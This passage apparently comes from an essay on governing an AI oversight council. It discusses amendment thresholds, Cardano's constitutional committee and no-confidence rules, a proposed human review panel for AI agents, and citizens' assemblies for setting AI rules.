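An amendment therefore needs at least as large a vote and as long a delay as the strictest rule it can change. For the council, that means at least seven of the nine seats and 48 hours. *A First Step Towards On-Chain Decentralized Governance*, the specification for voting on the Cardano blockchain, has a similar rule for proposals that change several technical settings at once. If the settings belong to groups with different thresholds, the highest threshold applies to the whole proposal.

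Members can weaken the seven-vote rule without changing the number of votes it requires. If the charter said "seven votes" instead of "seven of nine seats", adding four seats would turn seven votes into a bare majority of 13. If members redefined "loosening" to exclude rented machines, requests involving those machines would no longer need seven votes. Changes to the size of the council, the definitions, how members are appointed and the list of their keys should therefore count as amendments.

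Members can also abuse their power by raising a threshold. Suppose seven of the nine members are about to leave office and vote to require all nine votes for future amendments. Any single member could then block every later amendment, including one to restore the old threshold. The charter can prevent this by requiring any change to the threshold to pass under both the old threshold and the new one. The seven members' proposal would then fail without the other two votes.

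The company must not be able to amend the charter alone, or it could do what Meta did with its content rules. But if every amendment also needs the company's consent, the company can block changes to rules that favour it. Its veto should therefore cover only changes to its own duties, such as how much it pays.

### Rules that nobody can correct

Rules that guard against hasty amendments can also make mistakes harder to correct. The seven-vote rule, which can block about a quarter of harmless requests, would block good amendments just as often, and a unanimity rule would block most of them.

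A single decision can also make later corrections impossible. In a security analysis of Cardano's design, Hammond gives the example of a vote that cuts the maximum size of a block (the unit in which the blockchain records transactions) to zero. No further proposal could then pass, even one to restore the old size. He suggests building in a check on such proposals. The council could also lose the ability to make corrections if it cancelled all its members' keys before new ones worked, so the permissions software should reject any change that would leave nobody able to make the next one.

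Renewal dates can make a charter less rigid. If a clause expires after five years, members have to reconsider it, and its critics do not need seven votes to raise the question. But the charter has to specify what replaces an expired clause. If the seven-vote rule lapsed into a simple majority, five members could weaken it by refusing to renew it. An equally strict temporary limit should replace any limit that expires.

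Another answer is to have a second body ratify amendments. Suppose an amendment needs six council votes and then a majority of a separate panel of five. In the table, each person is assumed to misjudge an amendment with probability 0.2, independently of the others.

| Rule for amendments | Passes a harmful amendment | Passes a good amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of nine council members | 0.031% | 74% |
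| Six of nine, then three of a separate five | 0.018% | 86% |

The second rule does better on both counts, although it requires fewer council votes. It departs from the principle that an amendment needs at least seven votes, so it is safe only if the panel is independent of the council. If the same chief executive appoints both bodies, or both read the same faulty report, the advantage disappears.

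A longer delay discourages haste without giving more people the power to block a change. A 48-hour wait may be enough for one permission, but an amendment affects every later decision and outsiders need time to study it, so the charter could set a 60-day wait for amendments. It could also let six members pass an amendment by voting for it twice, a year apart, if three seats have come up for appointment in between. This would make it hard for a temporary majority to change the rules while still letting a lasting one correct a mistake.

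### A committee that voters can dismiss

Cardano has a constitutional committee that checks whether proposals comply with the network's written constitution. Talmon and Elem (2026), in *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*, describe an interim committee of seven members with one vote each, at least five of whom had to approve a proposal. The committee is not supposed to judge whether a proposal is a good idea. No program can enforce that limit, so Cardano relies on the voters' power to replace members who overstep it.

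The voters remove the committee through a motion of no confidence. According to Talmon and Elem, the motion needs 67% of the votes of elected representatives, who vote on behalf of holders of Cardano's currency, and 51% of the votes of the operators who run the network. The committee has no vote on its own removal. If the motion passes, all members lose their powers at once, and most other business has to wait.

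| Decision | Before a new committee takes office |
|---|---|
| Elect a new committee | Can pass, because it never needs the old committee's approval |
| Adopt a new constitution | Blocked |
| Make a major software upgrade | Blocked |
| Change technical settings or voting thresholds | Blocked |
| Spend from the treasury | Blocked |

Under Cardano's specification, proposals stay pending until they expire, but the new committee has to approve them. Talmon and Elem instead say that pending proposals needing the committee's approval are dropped. They also say that network operators vote on a new constitution, while the specification gives them no such vote. An AI council's charter should settle these points in advance, because a dispute over them is most likely when nobody is in office to resolve it.

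The block gives voters a reason to elect a new committee quickly, and it prevents them from dismissing a committee to pass a proposal it rejected. A similar block can occur when members' terms expire, because a committee that falls below its minimum size cannot approve anything. Cardano therefore suggests staggering the terms, with perhaps a third ending each year.

An AI council could copy the block on new permissions, but it would also need someone who could order an emergency stop during a vacancy. While Cardano's committee is vacant, the network keeps running under its old settings, which is usually safe. If all nine members of the AI council were dismissed, nobody could order an emergency stop. The outgoing members should keep that one power until their successors take office, unless they were dismissed for abusing it. In that case, the charter should name an outsider to hold it.

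Cardano also makes a voter's influence proportional to wealth. In March 2026 people had assigned voting rights for only 15.7% of the currency in circulation, so votes representing about 10.5% of the total, two-thirds of the assigned share, were enough to meet the representatives' threshold. The 20 largest representatives held 63.6% of the active votes, and 94% of people who had chosen a representative had never switched. Talmon and Elem think such low participation makes a vote less legitimate, even when it follows every rule.

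### A human panel for AI agents

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, proposes similar institutions for businesses run by AI agents. Under the proposal, separate groups of agents write the working rules, do the work and check it. A *System Charter* sets the limits for all of them, and people can override the agents. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the design runs on NetX's own blockchain.

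In a hypothetical case, an agent withholds a €340,000 payment to a Brazilian trading company because of an old news report, and the company's lawyer complains that the problem it described has since been fixed. A panel of three has 72 hours to decide. Its members read the agent's recorded reasoning and conclude that it followed its rule correctly but that the rule is too strict. They vote 3–0 to release the payment and recommend an exception for similar cases. The system files their reasons as a precedent for later panels.

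The recommended exception then goes through a 48-hour internal review. Software checks it for conflicts with existing rules and tests it against the constraints on other work. A human board must sign it before it takes effect. This order is sensible because software can find contradictions more reliably than a tired committee, but people still need to judge whether a consistent rule is wise.

The panel is not fully independent, because one of its three members is a compliance officer at the firm that held back the payment. It also grants the release itself instead of sending the case back, which is acceptable for one payment but would be risky for a permission that nobody can undo. The case is invented, so it is not evidence that real panels could reach such a decision in three days. Ruan acknowledges that the design needs more theoretical work before it can count as legitimate in the first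 sense, and that it is unclear when all participants would agree to its outcomes.

### Who speaks for the public

A council of nine can publish its reasons and hear appeals, but most of the public did not choose its members. They can say they considered the public's interests, but not that the public agreed. Frazier makes this criticism of the Oversight Board, whose lawyers, former policymakers and civil society figures have no direct connection to Meta's users. Asking everyone is difficult too. Facebook once let its users vote on some policies, but ended the experiment because turnout was low.

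In a *citizens' assembly*, organisers choose ordinary people at random, give them time and evidence, and ask for a recommendation. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters approved repeal in a 2018 referendum. The assembly could only recommend the change, so its success depended partly on a vote open to all voters.

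Frazier proposes a similar body for AI in the United States. A hundred randomly selected people would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, researchers and members of the public. A public submission would need 100,000 signatures. Federal contracts could require a company to train its models on one of the three, but the company would be free to decline and sell to other customers.

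Random selection reaches people whom appointers overlook. If a group makes up 10% of the population, there is a 39% chance that nine people chosen at random will include none of its members, compared with 0.003% for a hundred people. A randomly selected assembly may still disagree with the public. If 55% of people favour a policy and a hundred members vote as they would have before joining, a majority of them will favour it only about 82% of the time. Members are also supposed to learn and change their minds, which makes their judgement better informed but less like the public's.

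Whoever writes the training materials and picks the options can also steer the result. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would prepare the materials, and a government agency would assess the submissions. He warns of "participation washing", in which a company consults the public for show. For example, a company could let an assembly debate a chatbot's tone but decide on its own whether to release the model.

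An assembly also cannot meet within an hour to stop a data leak, and few of its members could read a permissions file without help. It is better suited to slower questions, such as which kinds of experiment need the consent of people living nearby. The council would apply the assembly's answers to individual requests. Neither the council nor the company could change those answers without calling another assembly.
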